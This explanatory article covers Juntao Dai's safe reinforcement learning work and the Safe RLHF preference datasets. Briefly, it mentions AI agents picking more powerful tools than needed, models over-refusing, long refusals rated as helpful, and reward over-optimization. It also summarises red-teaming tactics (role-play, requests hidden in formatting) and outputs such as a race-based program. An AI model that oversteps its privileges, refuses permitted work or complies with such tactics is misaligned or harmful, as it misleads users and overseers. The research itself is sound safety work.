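# Juntao Dai, Safe RLHF and the PKU-Alignment safety preference datasets

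## Who is Juntao Dai, and what did he bring from safe reinforcement learning?

Juntao Dai, who also publishes as Josef Dai, is a Chinese AI safety researcher. He works on training large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to answer usefully without producing harmful text. His best-known paper, Safe RLHF (2024), came from PKU-Alignment, Yaodong Yang's research group at Peking University. He has also helped create several datasets in which people judged the output of AI models for helpfulness and harm, beginning with BeaverTails (2023).

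Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. A model can avoid doing harm by refusing every awkward question, but then it is of little use, and if it obeys every request it will eventually help someone commit a crime. Safe RLHF handles the conflict by training a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a learned measure of harm below a limit. The idea of a limit comes from safe reinforcement learning, the field Dai worked in before he turned to language models. Researchers in that field maximise a reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behaviour below a set level, mostly with simulated robots.

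### Posts and papers

Most of what is public about Dai's career comes from the affiliations on his papers. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presented a new algorithm at AAAI, a large AI conference. Dai and Jiaming Ji shared first authorship, and both gave Zhejiang University in Hangzhou as their affiliation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) listed both at Peking University's Institute for AI. Yang is a researcher and doctoral supervisor at that institute, and Peking University also describes Yang as executive director of its Center for AI Safety and Governance.

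Dai's papers on language models began to appear at about this time. The dblp bibliography page for Josef Dai lists Dai third of ten authors on BeaverTails and first of eight on Safe RLHF.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still listed Dai at Zhejiang in March 2025. A month later, the Singapore Conference on AI's contributor page, *Juntao DAI* (2025), described him as a researcher at the LLM Safety Center of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The most recent source, from June 2026, is *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that pick more powerful tools than they need. It lists him at both the Beijing Academy and Peking University's Institute for AI. These affiliations overlap, so they can't be read as a sequence of jobs.

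His place in the author lists has also shifted. Three of the 2026 papers on his ACL Anthology author page, *Juntao Dai*, list him last, which in computer science is usually the senior author's place. His profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *Juntao Dai*, lists one interest, "RLHF", and three organisations: OmniSafeAI, PKU-Alignment and Physis AI. TMTPOST's *Physis Raises Over $100 Million in Seed++ Round* (2026) reports that Ji co-founded a company called Physis, but it does not mention Dai, and membership of a Hugging Face organisation does not prove employment.

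### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this to language models, which have no ready-made reward. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which gives a preference pair. A second network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give the preferred answer the higher score. Dai and colleagues set out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores each finished answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.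 Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Without it, the language model tends to drift towards kinds of answer absent from the reward model's training data, where scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

### Reward under a cost limit

An ordinary reward model gives one number per answer, so harm can enter only as a deduction from that number. Safe reinforcement learning keeps two accounts. Its standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. A plain Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit b.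 If C(π) is the average total cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

A designer may add several costs, each with its own limit. In one common test, a small simulated car receives reward for reaching a series of goals and incurs a cost for getting too close to traps and obstacles. The cost limit is 25 per episode.

The simpler alternative is reward shaping, which subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed weight. The designer has to guess the weight. If it is too low, the car drives through the traps, and if it is too high, the car hardly moves. The right value also changes from task to task. With a constraint, the designer sets the tolerable amount of cost and the algorithm finds the weight. But the limit applies to an average, so a car that collects a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half still meets a limit of 25.

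The weight that the algorithm looks for is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. It turns the constrained problem into a contest over a single expression, J(π) − λ(C(π) − b), which the policy tries to raise and λ tries to lower. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost.
2. Measure the average cost and move λ in proportion to C(π) − b, never letting it fall below zero.

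λ grows when the policy exceeds the cost limit, giving cost more weight in the next round, and shrinks when the policy is under the limit, so that reward has more influence. Ideally, λ settles at the value that holds the cost right at the limit, or at zero if the policy would stay within the limit without a penalty.

### Why the multiplier lags

Dai and colleagues started from earlier convergence analyses, which had found that λ updates more slowly than the policy. When the cost first crosses the limit, λ is still small because no earlier violations have increased it, so the policy keeps breaking the limit for many rounds. Once λ is large enough to reduce the cost, it keeps growing until the cost falls below the limit. It then takes as long to come down again, and during that time the policy is more restrictive than it needs to be. The cost can therefore swing around the limit, with unsafe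 behaviour each time it rises above it.

Other researchers had tried to avoid this. Some replaced the multiplier with a pure penalty on violations, but such a penalty generally matches the original problem only when its weight is very large or infinite, and large weights magnify estimation errors. Another method, CPPO-PID, kept the multiplier and adjusted it with the type of controller engineers use in thermostats. This reduced the swings but added three sensitive settings to tune.

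The algorithm of the AAAI paper, Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization or APPO, combines a multiplier with a penalty. Its derivation begins by turning the inequality into an equation. A slack variable p, which cannot be negative, stands for the unused part of the cost allowance, so that C(π) − b + p = 0. The method then charges the policy λ times the left-hand side, as before, plus σ/2 times its square, where σ is a penalty factor. The best value of p has a closed formula, and substituting it leaves an objective in which the pressure against cost at any moment has the weight

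max{0, λ + σ(C(π) − b)}.

Suppose the limit is 25, λ is 2 and σ is 0.5. A plain Lagrangian method penalizes cost with a weight of 2, whatever the current cost. In APPO, the weight starts rising from 0 at a cost of 21 and reaches 1 at 23, 2 at the limit and 5 at 31. The penalty therefore begins before the policy exceeds the limit and grows with the violation, without waiting for λ to change. APPO updates λ with the same expression, so the policy is already trained with the weight that λ will only reach at its next update.

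Dai and colleagues proved that the new problem has the same optimal solutions as the constrained one once σ exceeds some finite value, a guarantee that pure penalty methods often lack. They also derived that, near the optimum, the remaining violation is roughly the error in λ divided by σ, so a larger σ makes a badly set multiplier less harmful. The algorithm raises σ automatically whenever violations exceed 1/σ. Its policy step is based on Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that clips each update so that a new policy cannot gain by moving far from the one that collected the data. APPO clips the estimates of both reward and cost in a way that makes each more pessimistic.

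### How well APPO worked

The tests covered eight simulated tasks. An ant-shaped robot and a humanoid had to run under a speed limit, a ball and a car had to circle inside a safe zone, and a point-shaped robot and a car had to reach goals or press buttons among obstacles. Results counted as good only if the average cost met the cost limit. The table compares APPO with PDO (the plain Lagrangian method) and FOCOPS (a related method that caps λ). Each figure is a mean with a 95% confidence interval.

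| Task (cost limit) | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run (103.12) | APPO | 1062.9 ± 4.4 | 102.2 ± 6.6 |
| | PDO | 997.5 ± 8.8 | 80.9 ± 7.6 |
| | FOCOPS | 1058.2 ± 7.2 | 100.0 ± 7.4 |
| Point Goal (25) | APPO | 23.6 ± 4.1 | 24.3 ± 19.7 |
| | PDO | 16.2 ± 2.9 | 22.2 ± 5.3 |
| | FOCOPS | 22.8 ± 1.3 | 24.8 ± 3.5 |
| Car Button (25) | APPO | 2.2 ± 2.4 | 23.9 ± 52.3 |
| | PDO | 1.8 ± 2.6 | 23.9 ± 42.4 |
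| | FOCOPS | 1.6 ± 3.0 | 20.9 ± 34.1 |

PDO, the plain Lagrangian method, clearly did worse than APPO on Ant Run. Its cost ended well below the limit, and it earned less reward as a result, while APPO's cost ended just under the limit. Training curves for the same task show PDO's multiplier lagging behind its cost. When the researchers changed the limit to 60 and to 140, APPO's cost again settled close to it. But they called Ant Run a toy task, on which most algorithms find the best safe policy.

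The evidence that APPO beats the best Lagrangian alternatives on the harder tasks is thin. On Point Goal, its average cost was just under 25, with an interval from about 5 to 44, while FOCOPS earned nearly the same reward with a far steadier cost. On Car Button, the paper reports an average gain of 41% over three Lagrangian rivals, but every reward in that comparison has an interval wider than the reward itself. APPO's cost interval there runs from below zero, which is impossible for this kind of cost, to 76. On the humanoid task, CPPO-PID had a marginally higher mean reward than APPO, 4989.8 against 4989.2. The mechanism is still sound, and APPO kept its average cost under the limit on all eight tasks, which several rivals did not. CPO, a well-known earlier method, earned a reward of 15.2 on Car Button with a mean cost of 154.6.

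### From simulated robots to language

Such algorithms were hard to compare, partly because researchers lacked common tests. OpenAI had released a set of environments called Safety Gym, but it depended on a software package that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended it as Safety-Gymnasium. A user picks a robot (such as a simple point, a car or a four-legged ant), a task (such as reaching goals, pushing a box or pressing buttons) and a kind of constraint (such as costs for entering hazardous areas, knocking fragile vases or touching moving objects). Other versions have several robots acting together, camera images as the only input, or a pair of robotic hands. An accompanying library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms, which the researchers ran across 54 environments. Dai is ninth of the ten authors, so the benchmark is mainly other people's work.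 Members of the same circle also produced OmniSafe, a separate library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

Dai's own views on AI safety are hard to separate from those of his co-authors, because his opinions reach the public through joint papers. The Singapore Conference on AI page gives his name and title but no statement of his views. In the AAAI paper, he and his co-authors conceded a gap between the constrained decision process and the safety that people working alongside machines would need, and they planned to turn to stricter safety criteria. Ji and colleagues noted that safe reinforcement learning could already reduce the toxicity of language models. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* credits Yang's team with a wider statement of aims, the RICE principle, which names robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as goals. Roughly, a system should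 work reliably under unfamiliar conditions, people should be able to understand and correct it, and it should respect moral norms. A cost limit contributes most directly to ethicality, and only as far as the cost measures the right thing.

The mathematics carries over to language with little change. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the language model. The reward model supplies the reward. The cost is harder to obtain. A simulator can automatically record that a robot has knocked over a vase, but there is no such automatic record of harm in a chatbot's answer, so people had to read many answers and judge which were harmful before anyone could set a limit on harm.

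## What do BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and SafeSora record, and how were they labelled?

For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers marked question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe and ranked different answers to the same question. Dai shared first authorship of the paper with Jiaming Ji and Mickel Liu. PKU-SafeRLHF later extended the scheme to degrees of harm, and SafeSora extended it to generated video.

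### From question to ranking

The questions come from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output. Ji and colleagues collected over 28,000 of them from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic and a set of Chinese safety prompts, keeping only the opening question of each conversation. For the first release, Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote several answers to each question, with its word choice made more random so that the answers would differ.

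Suppose someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. One answer explains how to distract the staff, another refuses, and a third points out that theft is illegal and suggests where to find free food.

In the first stage, an annotator checks each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, theft and financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and dangerous misinformation. The annotator labels the pair "safe" only if it neither causes nor encourages harm in any category. The answer about distracting staff is unsafe because it falls under theft, and the other two are safe.

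In the second stage, annotators see all the answers with their safety labels and rank them twice. Under the harmlessness guidelines, a flat refusal counts as safe but ranks below an answer with advice, facts or legal grounds, so the suggestion about free food comes first and the theft plan last. For helpfulness, annotators ignore law and morality and judge only how well each answer gives the questioner what they wanted, so the theft plan comes first. A single overall ranking would have forced annotators to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Decoupled annotation records the two judgments separately and leaves that trade-off to whoever trains a model on them.

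Ji and colleagues had annotators judge each question and answer together because ordinary filters score each piece of text separately. Such a filter may block a question about theft even when a good answer would remove the risk. It can also miss a reply like "I agree!", which is harmless on its own but unsafe as a response to an antisemitic claim.

When ranking answers on harmlessness, annotators had to place every answer labelled safe above every answer labelled unsafe, however polite or vague the unsafe one was. This kept the rankings consistent with the labels, because the cost model is later trained on both. Since a wrong label also produces a wrong ranking, annotators could flag labels they doubted, and the researchers rechecked those cases.

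The labels largely leave out honesty. Annotators considered factual errors only where they touched on personal safety, law or morality. For example, the guidelines class a completely wrong account of the events of 6 January 2021 as safe, but they class an answer that approves of eating 4,000 mg of salt as unsafe.

### What the larger release contains

The larger of the two releases has 333,963 labels for 99,734 unique question-answer pairs, which come from 16,851 prompts. Each pair was labelled by 3.34 different workers on average, and 44.64% of the labels are "safe". The release also has 361,903 preference pairs for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. The smaller release has about 30,000 question-answer pairs, each labelled by only one worker, so it can't be used to measure how often people disagree.

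The harm categories overlap, and some have many more examples than others. Discrimination and hate speech often occur together (a correlation of 0.41), while child abuse and animal abuse are rare compared with violence. A filter trained on the data therefore learns from few examples of some serious harms.

Ji and colleagues trained such a filter and tested it on 140 red-team prompts, ten for each category. Alpaca-7B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-7B and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo answered the prompts, and the filter, GPT-4 and human annotators each judged every answer. All three rated the Alpaca models less safe, and Vicuna-7B about as safe as gpt-3.5-turbo. GPT-4, a much larger model than the filter, matched the human judgments more closely. The three sets of judgments also differed more for the Alpaca models, which suggests that unsafe answers are harder to classify than safe ones.

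Two commercial filters did worse on the same answers. Google's Perspective API reacted to keywords and often failed to account for context. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the Alpaca models' answers about terrorism, privacy violation, or drugs and weapons, although all three judges had flagged at least half of them. The test had only ten prompts per category, which is enough to show a gap this large but too few to rank filters of similar quality.

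An answer that fails can also be labelled "safe". In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless preference dataset. They read about 4,200 conversations that workers had chosen as the less harmful option. In 44.5% of them, the model had avoided harm only by failing, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. They then trained a classifier on their own labels, and it rated 19% of the answers labelled safe in BeaverTails as unhelpful.

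That 19% is a rough estimate. In validation, the classifier reached 79% accuracy on unhelpful answers but only 52% on acceptable ones, so it may have mistaken some good answers for failures. The audit also reports that 55% of BeaverTails answers are harmless, whereas the dataset paper reports that 55.36% are unsafe. The problem is still plausible, because Alpaca-7B was a weak model and its answers were sampled at a very random setting. Decoupled annotation offers some protection, because a nonsensical answer may do well on harmlessness but should do poorly on helpfulness.

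### Do separate rankings make annotators agree?

One argument for decoupled annotation is that people judge more consistently when they consider one criterion at a time. In the Safe RLHF paper, Dai and his co-authors reported that annotators agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness rankings and 66.53% of safety rankings, compared with 61.65% of single overall rankings. But in BeaverTails, agreement on the decoupled rankings was only 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness. These average 61.65%, the same as for the single ranking in the Safe RLHF paper.

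So asking two separate questions does not guarantee better agreement than asking one. But the comparison can't show that decoupling is useless, because the BeaverTails paper gives no agreement rate for a single ranking of its own answers. Two nearly identical answers are much harder to rank than a good one and a bad one, so a different mix of answers could alone change the rate by several points. The Safe RLHF figures are better evidence because they compare both methods within one project, where agreement was about five to seven points higher with decoupling.

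Chance inflates all these rates, since two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100, the BeaverTails rankings score about 25 for helpfulness and 22 for harmlessness. The safety labels, with a raw agreement of 81.68%, score about 63, so annotators were far more consistent about whether an answer was safe than about which of two answers was better.

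The project's early history also suggests that the list of categories helped more than the separate rankings did. In the first two weeks, workers already ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but they judged safety in the same sitting and without going through the 14 categories. They disagreed with the researchers so often, especially on topics such as gun control, that the researchers rejected every batch. Moving to two stages, with a yes-or-no question for each category, raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months, though daily discussions with the annotation company must have contributed too.

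Those later rates measure agreement with the researchers rather than agreement among annotators. The company chose its 70 workers from about 200 candidates, and each had to match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test. They earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, at least about twice Beijing's minimum wage. Ji and colleagues conceded that the workers' similar cultural backgrounds could narrow the preferences in the data. The entry test narrowed them further by removing people who judged harm differently from the researchers.

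### Degrees of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) presented *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a successor to BeaverTails, at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Dai is fifth of the paper's 13 authors. The dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, and 19 harm categories, including cybercrime, copyright, mental manipulation and environmental damage.

Language models wrote 77.6% of the questions in PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas BeaverTails took its questions from existing collections. The researchers gave the models sample questions for each category and asked for three new ones of increasing severity. Three small Llama-family models, trained to follow instructions on the Alpaca data, wrote the answers. The researchers then selected answers that differed from one another and removed garbled text, which they found 32% less often than in BeaverTails.

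Each unsafe pair also has a severity level. In the first version of the paper, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) defined the levels by who suffers and who has to respond:

| Level | Harm | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a limited social effect, with no law broken | Simple steps by the people affected |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death, and possibly a breach of law | Government or professional help |
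| Severe | Extremely serious harm to groups, such as mass casualties or large economic losses | National or international resources |

The middle level covers both a fraudulent investment scheme and violence that kills someone, and 72.5% of the unsafe pairs fall into it. The levels can separate a petty theft from a terrorist attack, but they show little about how most of the unsafe answers differ.

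Some of the definitions also reflect a particular political setting. The examples of moderate harm include "organized unauthorized medium-scale protests", and the earlier BeaverTails guidelines classed encouraging people to join demonstrations as violence and incitement. A model trained on such labels could learn to treat help with a peaceful protest as harmful.

The paper counts 166,800 items of preference data, in which annotators compared answers both on the two separate criteria and in a single overall ranking. PKU-Alignment's page on Hugging Face lists 83,400 rows in the main preference set and 81,100 in the single-ranking set, so the total probably counts most pairs of answers twice. Other researchers can compare the two methods directly because the same answers have both kinds of ranking.

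"Helpfulness" has a slightly different meaning in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The BeaverTails guidelines told annotators to disregard correctness, while the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines made accuracy the top priority. In one published PKU-SafeRLHF example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Annotators ranked an answer that warned of the consequences and recommended a lawyer as both more helpful and more harmless than one that gave bribery instructions. Under the BeaverTails rule that a more workable crime plan is more helpful, the instructions should have ranked higher on helpfulness. Either the new guidelines or the annotators' own scruples had brought helpfulness and harmlessness closer together.

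### Labelling with GPT-4

For PKU-SafeRLHF, 28 annotators chose labels after seeing GPT-4's recommendations and the reasons it gave. GPT-4 also did the first quality check, on 20% of the data, and people then checked further samples. Ji and colleagues say this arrangement made the labels much more consistent. They report that GPT-4's labels matched those of crowdworkers in 82.3% of cases and those of researchers in 86.2%, while crowdworkers and researchers agreed in 83.8%.

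These figures do not establish that people judged better with GPT-4's help. An annotator who reads a recommendation first may accept it, which raises agreement even when the recommendation is wrong. A proper test would need a comparison group of annotators who worked without the advice, and the 2024 version reports none. It also does not state whether the rates refer to safety labels or to rankings, so they can't be compared with the 62.39% and 60.91% for BeaverTails.

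The researchers used the labels to train a new filter and compared it with existing ones. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe pairs a filter flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe pairs it flags.

| Filter | Accuracy | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF filter | 93% | 94% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 88% | 87% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 78% | 59% | 5.5% |
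| Perspective API (Google) | 53% | 11% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 53% | 5% | 0.2% |

Part of this lead probably exists because the new filter was trained on the dataset's own definition of harm, while the Google and OpenAI tools cover a narrower range of problems. Its much smaller lead over Llama Guard 2 is more informative because that model was built for the same kind of task. The filter also identified severity with 85% accuracy overall, but its recall was only 64% for severe harm and 47% for minor harm. High overall accuracy is easier to reach when most unsafe cases belong to the middle level.

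Ji and colleagues also trained three Alpaca models on each kind of data. The next table shows how often each trained model beat the version from before this training, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, decoupled | PKU-SafeRLHF, single ranking | PKU-SafeRLHF, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (first version) | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
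| Alpaca2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Models trained on decoupled data did better than those trained on single rankings in every case, but the researchers used Safe RLHF for the decoupled data and ordinary RLHF for the single rankings, so the gain could come from either the data or the training method. The comparison between datasets is easier to interpret because the researchers used Safe RLHF for the decoupled data from both. When compared directly, models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beat those trained on BeaverTails more than 80% of the time on both criteria. Better-written answers, new questions and GPT-4's involvement may all have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

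All the answers still come from small models of one family, which Ji and colleagues chose partly so that university groups could afford to train on the data. Stronger models may cause kinds of harm that don't appear in these answers. The 19 categories also overlap somewhat, most visibly economic crime and white-collar crime, which have a correlation of 0.55.

People outside the group have used both BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. According to Ji and colleagues, Meta used BeaverTails for the safety filter released with Llama 3. AIMS's *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a page on a Stanford website, offers safety ratings from the newer dataset for 39,994 items. Both datasets have a licence that forbids commercial use. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the same data to train a harmful assistant. The licence would do little to stop this, since anyone willing to do it could reverse the harmlessness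 rankings.

### SafeSora and generated video

Dai led the next extension, *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which applied decoupled annotation to models that turn a written prompt into a short video. The team presented the dataset at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. It contains 14,711 prompts, 57,333 videos and 51,691 preference pairs. Real users wrote 44.54% of the prompts, mostly in public channels on the chat service Discord, and the researchers constructed the rest. About half of the prompts could lead to harmful videos, but annotators marked only 23.71% of the prompt-video pairs as harmful, probably in part because the video models of the time often failed to show what the prompt asked for.

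Annotators again judged prompt and output together. Before giving an overall verdict on helpfulness, they compared two videos on four points:

- **Instruction following:** whether the video shows what the prompt asked for.
- **Correctness:** whether objects move and look as they should, for instance whether people have all their limbs.
- **Informativeness:** whether something happens, as opposed to a camera passing over a still scene.
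- **Aesthetics:** which video looks better.

To judge harmlessness, annotators checked each video against 12 categories adapted from film ratings and advertising standards, then chose the safer video. The researchers discarded any comparison in which an annotator had preferred a video with a harm label to one without. This enforces the BeaverTails rule, but it also removes some of the disagreement that a dataset of subjective judgments might be expected to record.

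Instruction following correlated most strongly with the annotators' overall view of helpfulness, at 0.85. Informativeness sometimes conflicted with the other three points, perhaps because the models handled complicated scenes badly. For potentially harmful prompts, the more helpful video was not the safer one in 53.39% of comparisons. Two unrelated choices between two videos would differ half the time, so this figure mainly shows that helpfulness and harmlessness are nearly independent, though Dai and colleagues present it as confirmation that they conflict. Their near-independence is still a reason to record them separately, because neither ranking can replace the other.

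Dai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o, which can read images, could replace the annotators. They had it compare still frames from each pair of videos. It agreed well with people on harm labels, which often depend on a single frame, but poorly on preferences, and its agreement fell towards chance with more frames. They concluded that AI could not yet replace people in ranking videos. Human annotators showed a similar pattern in BeaverTails, agreeing with each other much more often on safety labels than on rankings.

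In the remaining experiments, the researchers used the data to train a filter for harmful prompt-video pairs and models that predict which video people will prefer. They also used the data to try to improve the generated videos, either by training a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the video generator or by adjusting the generator itself.

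## How does Safe RLHF train a model, and how well did it work?

Safe RLHF uses the rankings and safety labels to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, then trains a language model with both. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this three times in a row, starting from Alpaca-7B.

### The reward model and the cost model

Both scoring models start as copies of LLaMA-7B, the model underneath Alpaca. The researchers replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number for a whole answer. Training then tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one helpfulness pair, the reward model's loss is

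−log σ(R(better) − R(worse)),

where R is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the better answer leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13.

The cost model's loss has a matching term for harmlessness pairs, which trains the model to give the more harmful answer a higher score. But comparisons alone do not establish how much harm is too much. Each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every cost for one prompt and subtracting 10 for another would not change this term. A cost of zero would then have no fixed meaning, and a safe answer to one prompt could score higher than an unsafe answer to another.

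Dai and colleagues therefore added the safety labels to the loss. For one pair, the full cost loss is

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful)),

where C is the cost, and s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds only 0.13 to the loss through its label, while a safe answer with the same cost adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. The researchers interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the border and costs zero. Nobody has to write that answer, because the label already shows on which side of it the real one falls.

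To test the idea, they trained a cost model on the first round's data without the label terms. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly, but its scores matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. Adding the label terms raised these figures to 74.47% and 95.62%, so the labels seem to have improved the rankings as well. In the next two rounds, agreement with the labels fell to about 85%, perhaps because the improved language models made fewer obvious mistakes.

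### A limit on the average

Ideally, the language model would earn the highest possible expected reward while every answer it might give to any prompt had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a condition on every possible answer, because it works with averages over samples. Dai and colleagues replaced the ideal with an expected-cost constraint:

maximise E[R] subject to J_C = E[C] + d ≤ 0.

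Here E means the average over prompts and answers, and d is a safety margin that the researchers choose. With d = 0, the average cost must be zero or less, and with d = 3 it must be −3 or less. In *Safe RLHF* (2024), the slides for their talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, they describe d as a way to "overshoot the constraint". They set it to 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two. A margin makes unsafe answers rarer but doesn't exclude them, since very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

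### How the multiplier moves

Training alternates between improving the language model and updating the Lagrange multiplier λ, as in the simulated robot tasks. The update is

ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α · λ(k) · J_C,

where k counts the updates and α sets their size. A moving average of the costs of recent answers supplies the estimate of J_C. Because the rule changes the logarithm, λ always stays positive.

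In the round that produced Beaver-v2, λ started at 0.5, with α = 0.04 and d = 3. If the average cost is +2, J_C is 5, ln λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.1, and λ rises to about 0.553. If the average cost is −5, J_C is −2, ln λ falls by 0.04, and λ falls to about 0.480. An average cost of −2 is on the safe side of zero but would still raise λ slightly, because it is above the threshold of −3 set by d.

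The size of each change also depends on λ. If λ started at 2, the same J_C of 5 would raise it to about 2.98, an increase of almost half, compared with about a tenth in the example above. A small λ therefore grows slowly when new violations appear. Dai had designed APPO to counter this kind of lag, but Safe RLHF uses the plain Lagrangian method without APPO's extra penalty.

The language model's own training step maximises

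(reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ).

At λ = 0.5, reward has two thirds of the weight and cost one third. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large λ from making the training steps too large. The researchers build the usual penalty for drifting from the model as it was at the start of the round into both the reward and the cost, so after the division its strength doesn't depend on λ. They also mix in ordinary training on the Alpaca instruction data to help the model keep its general abilities. The original LLaMA training data would have been better for this, but they didn't have access to it.

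### Three rounds of training

In each round, the latest model generated three to six answers per prompt, and annotators labelled and ranked them. The researchers trained a new reward model and a new cost model on these labels and rankings, then used both to train the next language model. Each round had roughly 5,000 prompts, of which about 1,500 were unrelated to safety.

After the first round, the model already handled many of the safety prompts well, so the researchers red-teamed the latest model before each of the next two rounds and added the attacks that worked to the prompt set. They added 464 prompts before the second round and 636 before the third. Some attacks used role-play, asked for the advantages of something harmful or hid the request inside a formatting instruction. For example, Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that judged government officials by race. Sometimes the model refused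 but gave harmful information in the same answer. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but still compared knives and guns.

The table shows the safety labels for each round's answer pairs, which came from the model as it was before that round of training.

| Round | Model answering | Both answers safe | One safe | Neither safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpaca-7B | 12,811 | 4,837 | 13,687 |
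| 2 | Beaver-v1 | 18,786 | 5,398 | 6,339 |
| 3 | Beaver-v2 | 27,639 | 3,688 | 1,973 |

Pairs with two unsafe answers fell from 44% to 6% of the total, although the mix of prompts also changed. The third cost model therefore had far fewer examples of harm to learn from.

On a separate evaluation set, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The next table gives Beaver-v3's rating gain over Alpaca-7B and the percentage of direct comparisons it would win, based on the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

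| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | +363.86 (89%) | +237.98 (80%) |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 (80%) | +268.31 (82%) |

In the third round, helpfulness kept rising while harmlessness stayed roughly level. Dai and colleagues credit the multiplier, which puts less weight on cost once a model is safe enough. This explanation fits the design, but the prompts, the scoring models and several training settings also changed between rounds.

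The sample answers in PKU-Alignment's *Beaver Model Card* suggest how a model can be rated more helpful on harmful requests by refusing them. Asked how to launder money, Alpaca-7B explains several methods and Beaver-v1 refuses in a few sentences. Beaver-v3 also refuses, but its answers are longer, define the crime and in some cases suggest legal ways to invest or where to get advice. Alpaca-7B's explanation should count as more helpful under the BeaverTails guidelines, which excluded law and morality. But GPT-4 was given a definition of helpfulness that included accuracy, depth and politeness, so a long and courteous refusal could score well. For harmlessness, GPT-4 was also instructed that an answer already meeting the safety criteria "has to try to bring more helpful information". Its two ratings are therefore less separate than the two rankings in the training data.

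The project was expensive for a university group: annotation cost about $70,000 and computing equipment about $120,000. Each round took around three weeks of data collection, then 10 to 20 hours of training on a server with eight graphics processors.

### Did the separate parts matter?

Dai and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B in other ways to find out which parts of the method mattered. According to the first version of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 judged each resulting model against the original Alpaca-7B.

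For one comparison, the researchers trained a model with ordinary RLHF, using a single overall ranking that annotators gave the first round's answers. This model was clearly more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

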